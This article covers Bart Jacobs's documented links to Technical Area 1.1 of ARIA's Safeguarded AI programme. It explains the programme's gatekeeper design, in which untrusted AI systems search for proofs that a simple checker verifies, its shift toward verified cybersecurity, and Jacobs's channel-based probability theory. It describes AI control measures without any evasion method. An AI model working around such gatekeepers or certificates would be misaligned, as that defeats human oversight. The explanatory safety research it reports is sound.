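# Bart Jacobs and Technical Area 1.1 of ARIA's Safeguarded AI Programme

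## What is documented about Jacobs's part in the programme

Bart Jacobs is a computer scientist at Radboud University Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, who works partly on a mathematical theory of probability. Safeguarded AI is a British research programme that seeks mathematical guarantees for the behaviour of AI systems, and its Technical Area 1.1 (TA1.1) funds the underlying theory. Jacobs is not on the programme's published lists of the people it funds. Public documents link him to TA1.1 through his co-authors and the mathematics he shares with them. The closest documented link is a 2024 paper he wrote with two researchers funded by the programme.

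Jacobs holds a chair in computer security, privacy and identity. According to his Radboud University staff profile, *Prof. B.P.F. Jacobs (Bart)*, he works on both theoretical computer science and more practical research on security, privacy, intelligence, law and ethics. He started Yivi, an identity wallet app designed to protect users' privacy, and the social platform PubHubs, and he co-founded iHub, Nijmegen's interdisciplinary centre on digitalisation and society. He belongs to the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, has received an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council, and won the Stevin Prize in 2021. His theoretical work is the part that relates to Safeguarded AI. In it, he treats a conditional probability as a function, called a channel, that takes an input and returns a distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible outputs. He often draws channels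 as string diagrams, which are boxes joined by wires, with exact rules for redrawing them.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds research, has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI. The programme's current aim, according to ARIA's *Funded projects* page, is to show that fleets of AI agents can model and verify critical software and physical systems. The idea comes from Dalrymple (2023), who argued that nobody yet knew how to ensure that powerful AI systems interact with the real world as intended, and that combining scientific world models with proofs might solve this problem. A world model is a mathematical description of the environment in which an AI system acts. TA1.1 is meant to define the languages in which people, and later AI systems, write these models, the safety requirements and the proofs. ARIA calls the people and teams it funds "Creators".

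A second Bart Jacobs, who has been at KU Leuven in Belgium, works on a subject that sounds closer to the programme. Researchportal.be's *Bart Jacobs* page lists many of his projects on formal program verification, which uses logic to prove that software behaves as it should. His subjects include programs written in Rust, and he and his colleagues verified a Linux keyboard driver. Because Safeguarded AI also deals in proofs and verification, searching for the name and the programme together can easily turn up the wrong man. The affiliation on a paper, Nijmegen or Leuven, shows which of them wrote it.

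The evidence about whether Jacobs has a role in the programme varies considerably with the kind of role. He might hold a grant, or belong to a team whose leader holds one. He might work with funded researchers without receiving any of the programme's money himself. Or Creators might build on mathematics he published, which would not require his involvement.

### Grant holder or team member

ARIA filled TA1.1 through calls for proposals, and every project it lists came from a team or individual who applied, according to the June 2026 version of its *Funded projects*. The fullest list of successful applicants is on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page about the TA1.1 Creators. It gives the lead or leads of all 22 projects and also names team members for 14 of them. Neither Jacobs nor anyone with a Radboud affiliation appears as a lead or team member. Geography does not explain their absence, since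 ARIA funded two projects at Tallinn University of Technology and one at the University of Pisa, and some British-led teams had members at American universities.

The August 2026 version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page still does not name Jacobs. It lists the same 22 projects under the same leads, with seven now closed and 15 still active. Alex Kavvos's project at the University of Bristol, previously about a form of logic called two-dimensional Kripke semantics, had been retitled "Event Structures as World Models". The newer page names only the leads, so it would not show anyone who had since joined a team.

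Jacobs would have fitted best in the TA1.1 team led by Sam Staton of the University of Oxford, which works on categorical probability, Jacobs's own field. Categorical probability applies category theory, the mathematics of how structures fit together, to statistical models. The team's membership can be checked against a second list, on the project page, University of Oxford's *Employing Categorical Probability Towards Safe AI*, which dates the project from October 2024 to September 2026. The page names the same eight people as ARIA's list, and Jacobs is not one of them.

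These lists leave some people out. ARIA's entry for Filippo Bonchi's project at Pisa refers to "Filippo and team" but names only Bonchi, and the page has no category for advisers. The lists are therefore strong evidence that Jacobs did not lead a project, and fairly good evidence that he was not on a team when ARIA drew up the detailed version. They provide almost no evidence about whether he gave anyone informal advice.

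A grant would normally also be named in the acknowledgements of papers. In *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data*, Jacobs (2024) thanked three colleagues for discussions and named no funder. That paper came out in May 2024, before the Oxford project began, so it is weak evidence that he had no grant. Two papers from 2025 fall within the funding period and are stronger evidence. In *Discrete Boltzmann Distributions via Multisets and Their Coefficients*, published in July, Jacobs (2025) thanked two colleagues and named no funder. *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality* (Jacobs, Széles and Stein, 2025), published in December, has neither acknowledgements nor a funding statement before its references. Jacobs therefore continued to work on probability during the programme, and these papers contain no sign of ARIA funding. However, they are only part of what he published in those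 years, and a professor whose university pays his salary may have no funder to name.

### Collaborator without the programme's money

*A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román, October 2024) is the paper that most closely connects Jacobs to TA1.1. It proposes a small formal language for stating and solving probability puzzles such as the Monty Hall problem. Elena Di Lavore and Mario Román both belonged to Staton's team at Oxford, while Jacobs gave Radboud as his only affiliation.

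The three authors credited EuroProofNet, a European research network, for supporting the article as a whole, the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research for supporting Román, and ARIA's Safeguarded AI Programme for supporting Di Lavore and Román. Because they were this specific about who received support, they would presumably have named Jacobs too if the programme had supported his work on the paper. The statement is therefore the best single piece of evidence that he worked on it without the programme's support, though it covers only one paper at one date.

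Staton's project began on 1 October 2024, according to Oxford, and the paper came out that same month, so most of the work on it was probably done before the project began. It looks more like a collaboration among people who already knew each other's research than one that TA1.1 started. These researchers form a small circle. For discussions about the paper, Di Lavore and colleagues thanked Paweł Sobociński, who leads a TA1.1 project in Tallinn, Paolo Perrone, another member of Staton's team, and Márk Széles, who works with Jacobs at Radboud.

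Jacobs's connection with Fabio Zanasi of University College London goes back further. In 2021 they published a chapter on the logic of Bayesian reasoning, which means revising probabilities in the light of evidence, in a book that Alexandra Silva co-edited. That year they and Aleks Kissinger also published a paper on causal inference, which used what they called "surgery" on string diagrams to work out the effects of an intervention. Zanasi and Silva both later led TA1.1 projects. Zanasi's, which had closed by August 2026, aimed to find complete sets of axioms for string diagrams of probabilistic processes, and then to develop methods for analysing probabilistic graphical models piece by piece. These subjects are very close to those of his work with Jacobs. But both joint works appeared two years before the document in which Dalrymple first set out the idea for ARIA, so neither can count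 as a contribution to the programme.

Jacobs's colleagues have more recent ties to the TA1.1 researchers. In 2025 Széles wrote a paper with Di Lavore, Román and Sobociński, all three on TA1.1 projects. Dario Stein, also at Radboud, published with Perrone in 2023. Contact between Nijmegen and the TA1.1 researchers thus continued after the funding began, and some of it did not involve Jacobs.

Jacobs was not a speaker at the two-day discussion ARIA held in Birmingham in March 2024 to find research questions for TA1.1, before it called for proposals. ARIA's *Compositional World Modelling TA1.1 Theory Programme Discussion Report* (2024) names six people who gave short talks, including Staton, Di Lavore and Román, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who gave a longer one. Jacobs might still have attended, since most of the two days went on group work. ARIA wanted a gathering centred on applied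 category theory in the UK, with bridges to leading groups elsewhere, and that description would have suited him well. But the report has no attendance list, so it doesn't show whether he was there. Ordinary web searches for his name together with the programme's find no talk, workshop or university page that connects him with it, and his Radboud profile doesn't mention ARIA.

Jacobs can therefore fairly be called an "unfunded collaborator" in the sense that he wrote one paper with two funded researchers, but there is no evidence that he worked on TA1.1's own tasks.

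### Author of work that others build on

A mathematician's work can matter to a programme he takes no part in, as John Baez's does to Safeguarded AI. In August 2025 about 50 category theorists and software engineers from the programme met in Bristol. In *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, a blog post about the event, Baez (2025) wrote that he had "decided not to be part of this project", although some of his mathematics was in use there. He has long preferred to stay away from AI. His earlier work was on structured and decorated cospans, which join small models into larger ones and which his own team uses to model epidemics. By his account, this work helped to inspire a general theory of systems by David Jaz Myers, who leads a TA1.1 project at Topos Research UK. Matteo Capucci, another project lead, commented under the post that much of the category theorists' job is putting together things that already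 exist, and he mentioned Baez's work and probabilistic languages.

Jacobs may well be in a similar position, but the case for him rests on inference. Two TA1.1 projects, Staton's and Sobociński's, are built around categorical probability. Sobociński's explicitly uses Markov categories, an abstract setting in which one can run probabilistic processes one after another or side by side, and copy or discard their outputs. When Di Lavore and colleagues, including Jacobs himself, introduce Markov categories, they first cite a 2019 paper by Kenta Cho and Jacobs, then a 2020 paper by Tobias Fritz. Others cite Jacobs as well. An abstract for the thirteenth SYCO, a symposium on compositional structures, describes a construction that generalises the "hyper-normalizations" he introduced. *Layered Monoidal Theories I* (2026), a paper on string diagrams, cites four of his works, two of them written with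 Zanasi. These two texts show that his mathematics is used in the field from which ARIA drew many of its Creators, but they are not evidence of a link with ARIA.

Jacobs has also used the TA1.1 researchers' work. In their December 2025 paper, he and his colleagues use an operation that compares two values and keeps only the cases where they agree. They took its general definition from a 2023 paper by Di Lavore and Román, which is also older than the Oxford project. Jacobs and the TA1.1 researchers have been using each other's results for years, which makes it hard to separate any contribution of his from theirs.

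Unlike Baez, who said that the programme was using his ideas and named the theory they went into, Jacobs has made no known statement about the programme. No TA1.1 lead is on record as naming Jacobs's work as a source. Baez chose to stay out of the programme, but there is no evidence that ARIA approached Jacobs or that he applied.

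## What Technical Area 1.1 was set up to build

ARIA wanted a way to prove, before anyone gives an AI system an important job, that the system's chance of causing serious harm is below an agreed limit. TA1.1 was set up to supply the languages for writing such proofs. How much Jacobs's mathematics could contribute depends on what those languages have to express.

### From world model to proof certificate

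David "davidad" Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wrote its original thesis, which ARIA published in February 2024. One of the jobs he had in mind was balancing an electricity grid. In his plan, engineers first work with AI systems to build a world model, which describes mathematically how demand, power stations and transmission lines behave and what is uncertain about them. They also write a safety specification, perhaps that the chance of a blackout on any day must stay below some figure. Someone then proposes a controller, typically a neural network trained to make the grid's minute-by-minute decisions. An AI system searches for a proof that this controller, operating inside the world model, meets the specification. If it finds one, it writes out a proof certificate, a separate program checks the certificate, and the operators can put the controller to work.

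The specification depends on the world model because it concerns events in the world. A requirement that nobody comes to physical harm has no mathematical meaning until someone has described the people, the equipment and how the equipment can hurt them. A world model isn't needed to require that tiny changes to an image never change the label a neural network gives it, because this involves only the network's inputs and outputs.

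Finding a proof may take a very capable AI system whose workings nobody understands, but checking one is much easier, and the checker can be simple enough for people to verify. Dalrymple therefore thought it safe to leave the search to AI systems that nobody trusts. But a certificate only proves something about the world model, so if the model leaves out a way for the grid to fail, the proof doesn't cover it. He wanted teams of people to audit the models, so the modelling language had to be readable by humans as well as precise enough for proofs.

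Dalrymple called the whole safeguard a "gatekeeper". It was meant to work out the consequences of another AI system's possible actions and ensure that the system operated only within limits that people had agreed on. He planned to build it from frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, adapted to different jobs. Some would help experts write the world model and the specification, and he wanted to keep these at roughly human level. Others, possibly far beyond human ability, would search for proofs. A further training process would turn a frontier model into a controller whose behaviour was easy to verify. In the launch statement, ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), he compared the assurance he wanted with that of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

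His ambitions went well beyond the grid. He hoped that a working demonstration would help convince governments and AI developers that they could restrict frontier AI to arrangements of this kind and still make good money from it. In its April 2024 call for TA1.1 proposals, ARIA described the most ambitious goal as a combined model of every process critical to protecting humanity from catastrophe. A worldwide network of "safeguarding" AI systems would use the model to keep all other AI systems, and each other, within the agreed level of risk.

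### The form of the guarantee

Developers mostly test AI models by putting a large set of questions to them and counting the unsafe answers, or by having skilled people try to provoke bad behaviour. Dalrymple objected that both methods cover only what somebody thought of trying. He preferred a guarantee of this form:

For every C in I: E[the trajectory is unsafe] ≤ p%

C is one possible initial condition of the environment, and I is the family of initial conditions, possibly infinite, that the modellers consider plausible. Starting from C, the AI system and its environment interact and produce a trajectory, the sequence of states they pass through. The expression inside the brackets equals 1 if the trajectory is unsafe and 0 if it isn't, so its expected value, E, is the probability of an unsafe trajectory. That probability must be at most p% for every C in I, not just on average.

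ARIA applied the same rule to uncertainty about the world model. It wrote in the call that a single probabilistic model "lacks sufficient epistemological humility" because it treats the probabilities as known. The modellers should instead describe a class of models, and the limit has to hold for every model in the class.

A small example shows how demanding this is. Suppose a machine takes ten steps and has the same probability p of failing at each, independently of the others. Its engineers know only that p is between 0.1% and 0.2%. The machine gets through all ten steps with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, so the risk of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

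| Failure probability per step | Risk over ten steps | Within a limit of 1.5%? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 1.00% | Yes |
| 0.15% | 1.49% | Yes |
| 0.20% | 1.98% | No |

The machine is not guaranteed to meet a limit of 1.5%, although the favourable model meets it comfortably and the model in the middle of the range meets it narrowly. An engineer who took 0.15% as the best single estimate would have approved the machine, but would have been wrong to call it guaranteed.

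With a limit of 2%, the guarantee holds, and the certificate can be very short. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances, even if the failures are not independent, and ten times 0.2% is 2%. A checker only has to confirm that multiplication, and the argument covers every value in the range at once.

This example has two kinds of uncertainty. Whether the machine fails at a given step is a matter of chance, which the call terms stochasticity. The true probability of failure is somewhere between 0.1% and 0.2%, with no distribution given over that range, which is nondeterminism. ARIA wanted world models that could combine both with partiality, the possibility that a process never delivers a result. It suggested starting with credal sets, a standard form of imprecise probability. A credal set is a set of probability distributions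 that also contains every mixture of its members.

Real specifications would often be more complicated than a limit on failures. One of Dalrymple's examples in ARIA's thesis compares two runs of the same world model, one in which the AI controller acts and one in which it does nothing. Everything outside the AI's control, such as the weather, is the same in both. The probability that someone is harmed in the first run but would have been unharmed in the second must be below 1 in 10,000, so the limit covers only the harm the AI adds. A language for writing this specification must handle probabilities and "what if" questions together.

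### What the call asked for

ARIA said it opened TA1.1 first because most of the rest of the programme depended on its progress. The call, dated 11 April 2024, offered up to £3.5 million for the first year, which ARIA expected to divide among 10 to 16 awards. A second phase, with an estimated budget of £1.9 million, was to run from September 2025 to September 2026. The two phases together come to about 9% of the programme's £59 million. A separate area, TA1.2, would turn the theory into professional software.

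The end product was to be a single dissertation-length document defining the languages, which the other areas would use as a reference. ARIA planned to choose one Creator as lead author during the review of the first phase and to receive the document in the second phase.

Such a definition needs both syntax and semantics. Syntax sets the rules for what one may write. In the machine example, it would specify how to write "a step that fails with probability between 0.1% and 0.2%" and "do this ten times". Semantics assigns each permitted expression an exact mathematical meaning, here the set of all distributions over success and failure that the ten steps could produce. Without semantics, two engineers could read the same model differently and both be right, so a proof about the model would have no definite meaning.

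ARIA also asked for version control, which programmers use to record each change to their code so that they can combine, compare or undo changes. Applied to models, it would let someone replace the description of one power station and have the model of the whole grid update automatically. The call also included a harder requirement, that a small change to a model should need only a small change to the proof, so that adding a transformer would not mean proving the safety of the entire grid again.

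The call has a section on "technical metrics" but set very few numerical targets. Two were that a language should handle a neural network with 100 million parameters without treating it as a black box, and that it should support at least two kinds of certificate. Most of the rest of the section lists things the languages should be able to describe, including differential equations, games with several players, Bayesian networks (which represent how uncertain quantities depend on each other) and large language models.

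Applicants weren't expected to tackle the whole list, or even to understand all of it. Each had to pick a problem that was "plausibly critical" to the goal and define success precisely enough that a computer could, in principle, check it. ARIA would judge Creators partly by how much other Creators used their results, and would survey them confidentially about each other twice a year. This was a sensible precaution, because the call describes mathematical modelling as split into groups of researchers who don't know each other's abstractions, and 20 excellent but unconnected theories would have been of little use to the people writing the software.

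Category theory appealed to ARIA because it deals with composition, and the programme had very different models to combine. In one of Dalrymple's examples, a lockdown changes the demand for electricity, so a model of an epidemic may have to connect to a model of the grid, even though the two come from different sciences and use different mathematics. In its call, ARIA asked for three ways of joining models: feeding the output of one into another, running them side by side with a shared boundary on which they must agree, and switching between them as a system changes from one mode to another. Category theory has general rules for all three that don't depend on what the parts are made of. Nora Ammann, Dalrymple's successor, pointed out in her later version of the thesis that electronic circuits, string diagrams and several other common notations are all diagrams in the categorical sense. ARIA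 is therefore betting that a single foundation can accommodate them all.

Dalrymple wanted a framework in which experts could define their own kinds of thing, as physicists do when they use differential equations for both planets and pendulums. He thought early AI research had made the mistake of fixing in advance what kinds of thing the world contains.

The call's list of welcome themes begins with string diagrams and also includes imprecise probability. These themes are close to Jacobs's research, but he does not appear in TA1.1's founding documents. ARIA's later edition of the original thesis has 63 references, including papers co-written by Staton, Zanasi, Silva, Di Lavore and Román, but none by Jacobs. The call's seven references do not include him either. Both lists are selective, so his absence is not much evidence about the value of his work.

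### The change of course

The programme originally had three technical areas: TA1 for languages and tools, TA2 for machine learning and TA3 for applications. For TA2, ARIA intended to award £18 million to one non-profit organisation, and it funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals. The winner would have trained AI systems to write world models and search for proofs.

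ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, so many of the abilities TA2 was meant to develop would probably arrive soon without ARIA's help. He had told colleagues that he was more likely than not to select no team, and ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once.

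The £18 million went to TA1, whose scope grew from the control of physical systems to software, hardware and groups of AI agents. Dalrymple now favoured a formally verified firewall for a first demonstration.

Dalrymple then handed over the director's post to Ammann after almost three years, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (30 April 2026). Programme directors at ARIA usually serve three years. Ammann had helped to run the programme from the start, and Dalrymple stayed on as technical adviser.

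In a second thesis, published in May 2026, Ammann gave another reason for the change besides the speed of AI progress. International agreement to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers had become less likely, at least in time to matter, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. ARIA had also hoped that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but it now accepted that they had. A gatekeeper protects people from the AI system behind it but does much less to protect them from an attacker who uses a different system.

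That reasoning led to cybersecurity, and on 20 May 2026 ARIA opened a £20 million call for teams to write security-critical software and prove its key properties with AI's help. The teams work in eight-week cycles: six weeks to build and verify something, one for a separate team to attack it, and one to review the results and choose the next target. The obstacle to such work had always been the amount of labour it took. According to the call, verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. ARIA has since announced eight projects that share £22 million, under the label TA2, which now means applications.

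The second thesis changed TA1.1's purpose more than its mathematics. The aim is now to widen the range of systems that people can model formally, write safety specifications for and produce certificates about. ARIA still wants a common foundation that covers uncertainty both with and without known probabilities, and expects to find one in category theory. But it now assumes that AI agents, rather than people, will be the heaviest users.

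The probabilistic part may matter less for the new applications. Proving that a program never writes outside its own memory usually requires no probabilities, but a power grid or an epidemic can hardly be modelled without them. The cybersecurity teams are working with existing methods and don't have to wait for TA1.1. Theories of probability such as Jacobs's matter most for the physical and scientific systems that ARIA hopes to reach later.

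### What TA1.1 has delivered

Seven TA1.1 projects had closed by August 2026. They were led by Ohad Kammar, Fabio Zanasi, Vanessa Kosoy, Nobuko Yoshida, Alexandra Silva, Stefano Gogioso, and, jointly, Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs. ARIA already listed all seven as closed in November 2025. The end of the first funding phase, due in September 2025, is a more likely explanation for the closures than the change of course, especially since ARIA said at the handover that contracts, funding and objectives in TA1 would stay the same.

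The single definition does not seem to have appeared. It was originally due by September 2026. That May, ARIA wrote "We aim to deliver a reference definition", and in August its list of TA1.1 projects still described the document as the "intended output". Neither text names a lead author. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so the definition may simply be late.

The work published so far is more piecemeal. The second thesis recommends an April 2026 paper by two TA1.1 leads, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, on Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function assigns a number to each state of a system, rather like its energy, and if the number keeps falling, the system must settle down. It is a classic example of a certificate that is hard to find but fairly easy to check. The paper is about combining the functions for separate components into one for the whole system, which is the kind of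 composition ARIA asked for. The small language for probability puzzles that Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román published in 2024 covers far less than the planned definition.

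## Jacobs's channel-based probability and its use for world models

A world model has to predict what a system will do, incorporate evidence about what it has done, and predict the effects of interventions. Jacobs uses channels for all three. A channel c from a set X to a set Y maps each x in X to a probability distribution c(x) on Y. Here c(x)(y) is the probability of y given x, written P(y | x) in textbooks. Because each channel has a definite input type and output type, it is easy to see which channels can be composed.

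### Prediction and composition

Jacobs (2018), in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, uses a medical test as his main example. One per cent of people have a disease, and the test is positive for 90% of the ill and 5% of the healthy. The test is a channel s from health to results:

s(ill) = 0.90 positive, 0.10 negative

s(healthy) = 0.05 positive, 0.95 negative

To make a prediction, one pushes a distribution ω on X through a channel c and gets a distribution on Y:

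(c ≫ ω)(y) = the sum over all x of ω(x) · c(x)(y)

Here ω assigns probability 0.01 to "ill" and 0.99 to "healthy". The predicted probability of a positive result is 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0585.

A second channel d, from Y to Z, can follow the first. The formula for the two together adds up all the routes from x to z:

(d ∘ c)(x)(z) = the sum over all y of c(x)(y) · d(y)(z)

Suppose somebody reads the test result in the dark and gets it right 80% of the time. This adds a second channel, from results to readings. An ill person's result is then read as positive with probability 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.74, and a healthy person's with probability 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.23. These probabilities define a combined channel from health to readings, and applying it to the population gives the same answer as applying the two channels in turn. A modeller can therefore account for better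 lighting by changing only the second channel, leaving the description of the test as it is.

### Two rules for uncertain evidence

If the test result is certainly positive, the calculation is not in dispute. In the whole population, 0.9% of people are ill and test positive, and 5.85% test positive overall, so the chance of illness is 0.009 / 0.0585, or about 15%. Dividing by 0.0585 is the normalisation step, which makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1 again. If the result is certainly negative, the chance of illness is about 0.1%.

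Now suppose the result is only 80% sure to be positive. Two established rules, named after Richard Jeffrey and Judea Pearl, give very different answers. Under Jeffrey's rule, one averages the two certain cases:

0.8 × 15.4% + 0.2 × 0.1% = 12.3%

Under Pearl's rule, one weights the ill and the healthy by how well each fits the evidence, using the 0.74 and 0.23 from above:

(0.01 × 0.74) / (0.01 × 0.74 + 0.99 × 0.23) = 0.0074 / 0.2351 = 3.1%

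The rules differ in what "80%" means. Jeffrey's rule takes it as the new probability that the result is positive and treats the model's prediction of 6% as wrong. Jacobs calls this correction. Pearl's rule takes 80% as the strength of the evidence and combines it with what was known before, which Jacobs calls improvement. Positive results are rare, so most results that look positive in the dark are misread negatives. Among 10,000 people, 468 positive results look positive, but so do 1,883 negative ones. A result that looks positive therefore has only a 20% probability of being positive. Putting 20% into Jeffrey's rule instead of 80% gives Pearl's answer.

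| How sure the result is positive | Illness by Jeffrey's rule | Illness by Pearl's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 12.3% | 3.1% |
| 100% | 15.4% | 15.4% |

The second row shows the difference most clearly. A reading that is right half the time gives no information, so Pearl's rule leaves the chance of illness at 1%. Jeffrey's rule raises it to nearly 8%, because the model's predicted chance of a positive test is only 5.85%, far below 50%. Jeffrey's rule leaves the 1% unchanged only when the evidence matches that prediction. The order of the evidence can also affect the result with Jeffrey's rule, but never with Pearl's.

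Jacobs doesn't claim to know which rule is right in general, and admits that his advice on choosing between them is vague. In an informal survey for *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data*, he sent about a hundred colleagues in AI and medical statistics a question about a disease and three test results, two positive and one negative. Only 17 replied, and their answers varied considerably. Some calculated the probability of the results in Jeffrey's way and then updated in Pearl's. This confusion would matter in a safety specification, because a hospital that had to act whenever the chance of illness exceeded 5% would act under one rule and not under the other.

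Jacobs's notation at least forces the modeller to choose between Jeffrey's rule and Pearl's. Jeffrey's rule needs a distribution as evidence. Pearl's needs a predicate, which gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers need not add up to 1. A modeller who writes down either one states an assumption that "80% sure" leaves open.

### Why normalisation gets in the way

Normalisation is easy to do once, at the end of a calculation, but it causes problems when people build a model from parts. The earlier example of a certain positive test can be split into two parts. The first draws a person from the population. The second tests that person, keeps the case only if the result is positive, and reports whether the person is ill. It keeps 0.90 of the probability for an ill person and 0.05 for a healthy one. Joining the parts and then normalising gives the correct 15%.

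If an engineer normalises the second piece before joining it to the first, the 0.90 for an ill person becomes 1, because "ill" is the only outcome left, and the 0.05 for a healthy person also becomes 1. This removes the difference between the two numbers, which was the evidence from the test. The joined model then puts the chance of illness at 1%, the same as if nobody had taken a test.

Di Lavore and colleagues avoid this in their 2024 language by allowing probabilities that add up to less than 1. The missing part belongs to the cases that an observation has ruled out. Their first example is the Monty Hall problem. A car is behind one of three doors, and the player has picked the middle one. The host, who knows where the car is, opens the left door and shows that it isn't there. Should the player switch to the right door? The program has four lines:

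| Line of the program | Probabilities after it |
|---|---|
| Place the car at random | left 1/3, middle 1/3, right 1/3 |
| The host picks a door that is neither the player's nor the car's | car left and host right 1/3; car middle and host left 1/6; car middle and host right 1/6; car right and host left 1/3 |
| Observe that the host picked the left door | car middle and host left 1/6; car right and host left 1/3 |
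| Return the position of the car | middle 1/6, right 1/3 |

The remaining probabilities add up to 1/2, which the authors call the validity: the probability of what the player saw. Dividing each probability by it gives 1/3 for the middle door and 2/3 for the right one, so the player should switch.

In a variant, the host slips on a banana peel and accidentally knocks the left door open, again revealing no car. The program loses the line in which the host picks a door and has only an observation that the car is not on the left. The validity is now 2/3, and the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide the car. In both versions, the player sees an open door with no car behind it. Most of the dispute over this puzzle comes from leaving the host's behaviour unstated, which is hard to do when that behaviour has to be written as a line of the program.

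The authors also proved that it is safe to normalise after every line. If f is the program so far, g is the rest and n stands for normalisation, then

n(f ; g) = n(n(f) ; g)

The running result can be normalised any number of times, as long as the part still to come is left unchanged. A 2016 paper whose authors included Sam Staton and Ohad Kammar, both later TA1.1 leads, already included this fact for ordinary finite probability. The 2024 proof uses only copying and discarding of values, so the result also holds in more general settings.

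### Conditioning by redrawing a diagram

That rule suits a program that runs from top to bottom. In a network, one may want to condition on something in the middle and see the effect elsewhere. Jacobs and colleagues do this with string diagrams in their December 2025 paper. They bend the wire that carries the evidence to make it an input, and draw a shaded box around whatever needs normalising. Earlier researchers had rules for pulling channels out of a shaded box and for merging nested boxes. The new paper adds a rule for removing the box.

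The rule applies when a distribution produces a value and the diagram copies it, then uses one copy as evidence. If that copy is x, the other must also be x, so a plain wire can replace the box. In the medical example, 0.9% of people are ill and test positive, and 0.1% are ill and test negative. Dividing both by the 1% who are ill gives 90% and 10%, which are the test's own figures, so the prevalence cancels out. If nobody were ill, this would mean dividing by zero, so the rule requires "full support", meaning that every possible value has a probability above zero.

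The authors apply the rule to a well-known example about smoking. An illustrative table records how often smoking, tar in the lungs and cancer occur together. In it, 68% of smokers and 19% of non-smokers have cancer. Part of that gap may come from an unmeasured genetic trait that makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. The model assumes that smoking causes cancer only through tar, and that the trait has no direct effect on tar.

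To find out what smoking itself does, the authors cut the wire leading into "smoking", so that the trait no longer influences it. They then redraw the diagram until the table supplies everything in it. The resulting calculation is short. Tar is present in 59.5% of smokers and 4.8% of non-smokers. With smokers and non-smokers weighted by their share of the population, the chance of cancer is 75.6% with tar and 22.8% without. The chance for someone made to smoke is therefore

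0.595 × 0.756 + 0.405 × 0.228 = 0.54

and for someone kept from smoking it is 0.25. Smoking still does most of the damage, but the gap is much smaller than the raw figures suggest. Jacobs, Aleks Kissinger and Fabio Zanasi had reached the same two numbers in 2021 by moving the problem into a larger mathematical setting, which the new method makes unnecessary. Full support matters here too. If all smokers and no non-smokers had tar in their lungs, the table could not separate the effect of tar from that of the trait.

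Two of the paper's other examples are closer to what TA1.1 needs. One is a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to work out how component faults cause a whole system to fail. Conditioning on one intermediate fault gives a channel in which the system fails with probability 1/8 if the fault is present and never fails if it is absent. Conventional software computes such probabilities for one piece of evidence at a time. The channel gives them for every input, so an operator could compute it in advance.

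The other example is about whether treatment would have saved a patient who went untreated and died. The authors draw the patient's history twice, once as it happened and once with treatment, and feed the same chance events into both. The probability that treatment would have saved the patient is 1/46, or about 2%. Dalrymple's sample specification about the harm an AI adds has the same form. A modeller could thus use one set of boxes and wires to predict, to take in evidence and to ask "what if".

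### From one number to a bound

All these calculations start from exact probabilities and end with a single number, but a TA1.1 guarantee has to hold for every model in a class. Suppose the prevalence of the disease is somewhere between 0.5% and 2%. If the test is definitely positive, the chance of illness is then anywhere from 8% to 27%. With one unknown, repeating the calculation at both ends of the range is enough. A larger model has many unknowns, and it is important to know when two parts of it depend on the same one.

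Liell-Cock and Staton (2024) tackle this problem in *Compositional imprecise probability*. A plant might choose between two pumps by tossing a fair coin. The first pump fails if a certain valve is open, the second fails if it is closed, and nobody knows the valve's position. The chance of failure is 50% either way. If each pump had its own valve, the chance could be anything from 0% to 100%. An engineer who works out a range for each pump separately and then combines them will get 0% to 100% in both cases, which is too wide to be useful for the plant with one valve.

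Their solution is to name every unknown choice, so that parts of a model share an unknown exactly when they use the same name. They proved that the resulting bounds are never looser than those from the standard method, which combines sets of distributions without names. They also showed why some such device is necessary. One seemingly harmless rule lets steps that don't depend on each other swap places, and another lets a step common to both branches of an "if" move in front of the "if". Without names, these two rules together make the one-valve plant and the two-valve plant equivalent.

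Both authors belong to the TA1.1 project at Oxford. The University of Oxford project page lists imprecise probability first among the project's first-year aims, as a way to bound the probability of unsafe behaviour. The paper came out in May 2024, before the project started, so TA1.1 seems to have funded continued work on an existing idea.

Zanasi has combined this work with Jacobs's favourite subjects. *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Sarkis and Zanasi, 2025) turns a variant of the Oxford system into string diagrams with an extra kind of wire. The diagrams can represent programs that mix unknown choices, chance and conditioning, and the extra wires can also represent interventions on a Bayesian network. Lobski, a student of Zanasi's, has worked on describing one system at several levels of detail, which large models also require. His *Layered Monoidal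 Theories* (2025) joins such descriptions in a single diagram, and probabilistic channels are one of its six case studies.

### Continuous quantities, time and scale

Jacobs's examples have finite lists of outcomes, whereas voltages and temperatures vary continuously. The basic definitions of channels and updating extend to continuous quantities without much difficulty, but the box-removal rule does not, because Jacobs and colleagues rely on a property of comparisons that fails for such quantities. For example, a thermometer with a continuous scale has zero probability of showing any given value, so observing exactly 20 degrees leaves no probability to normalise.

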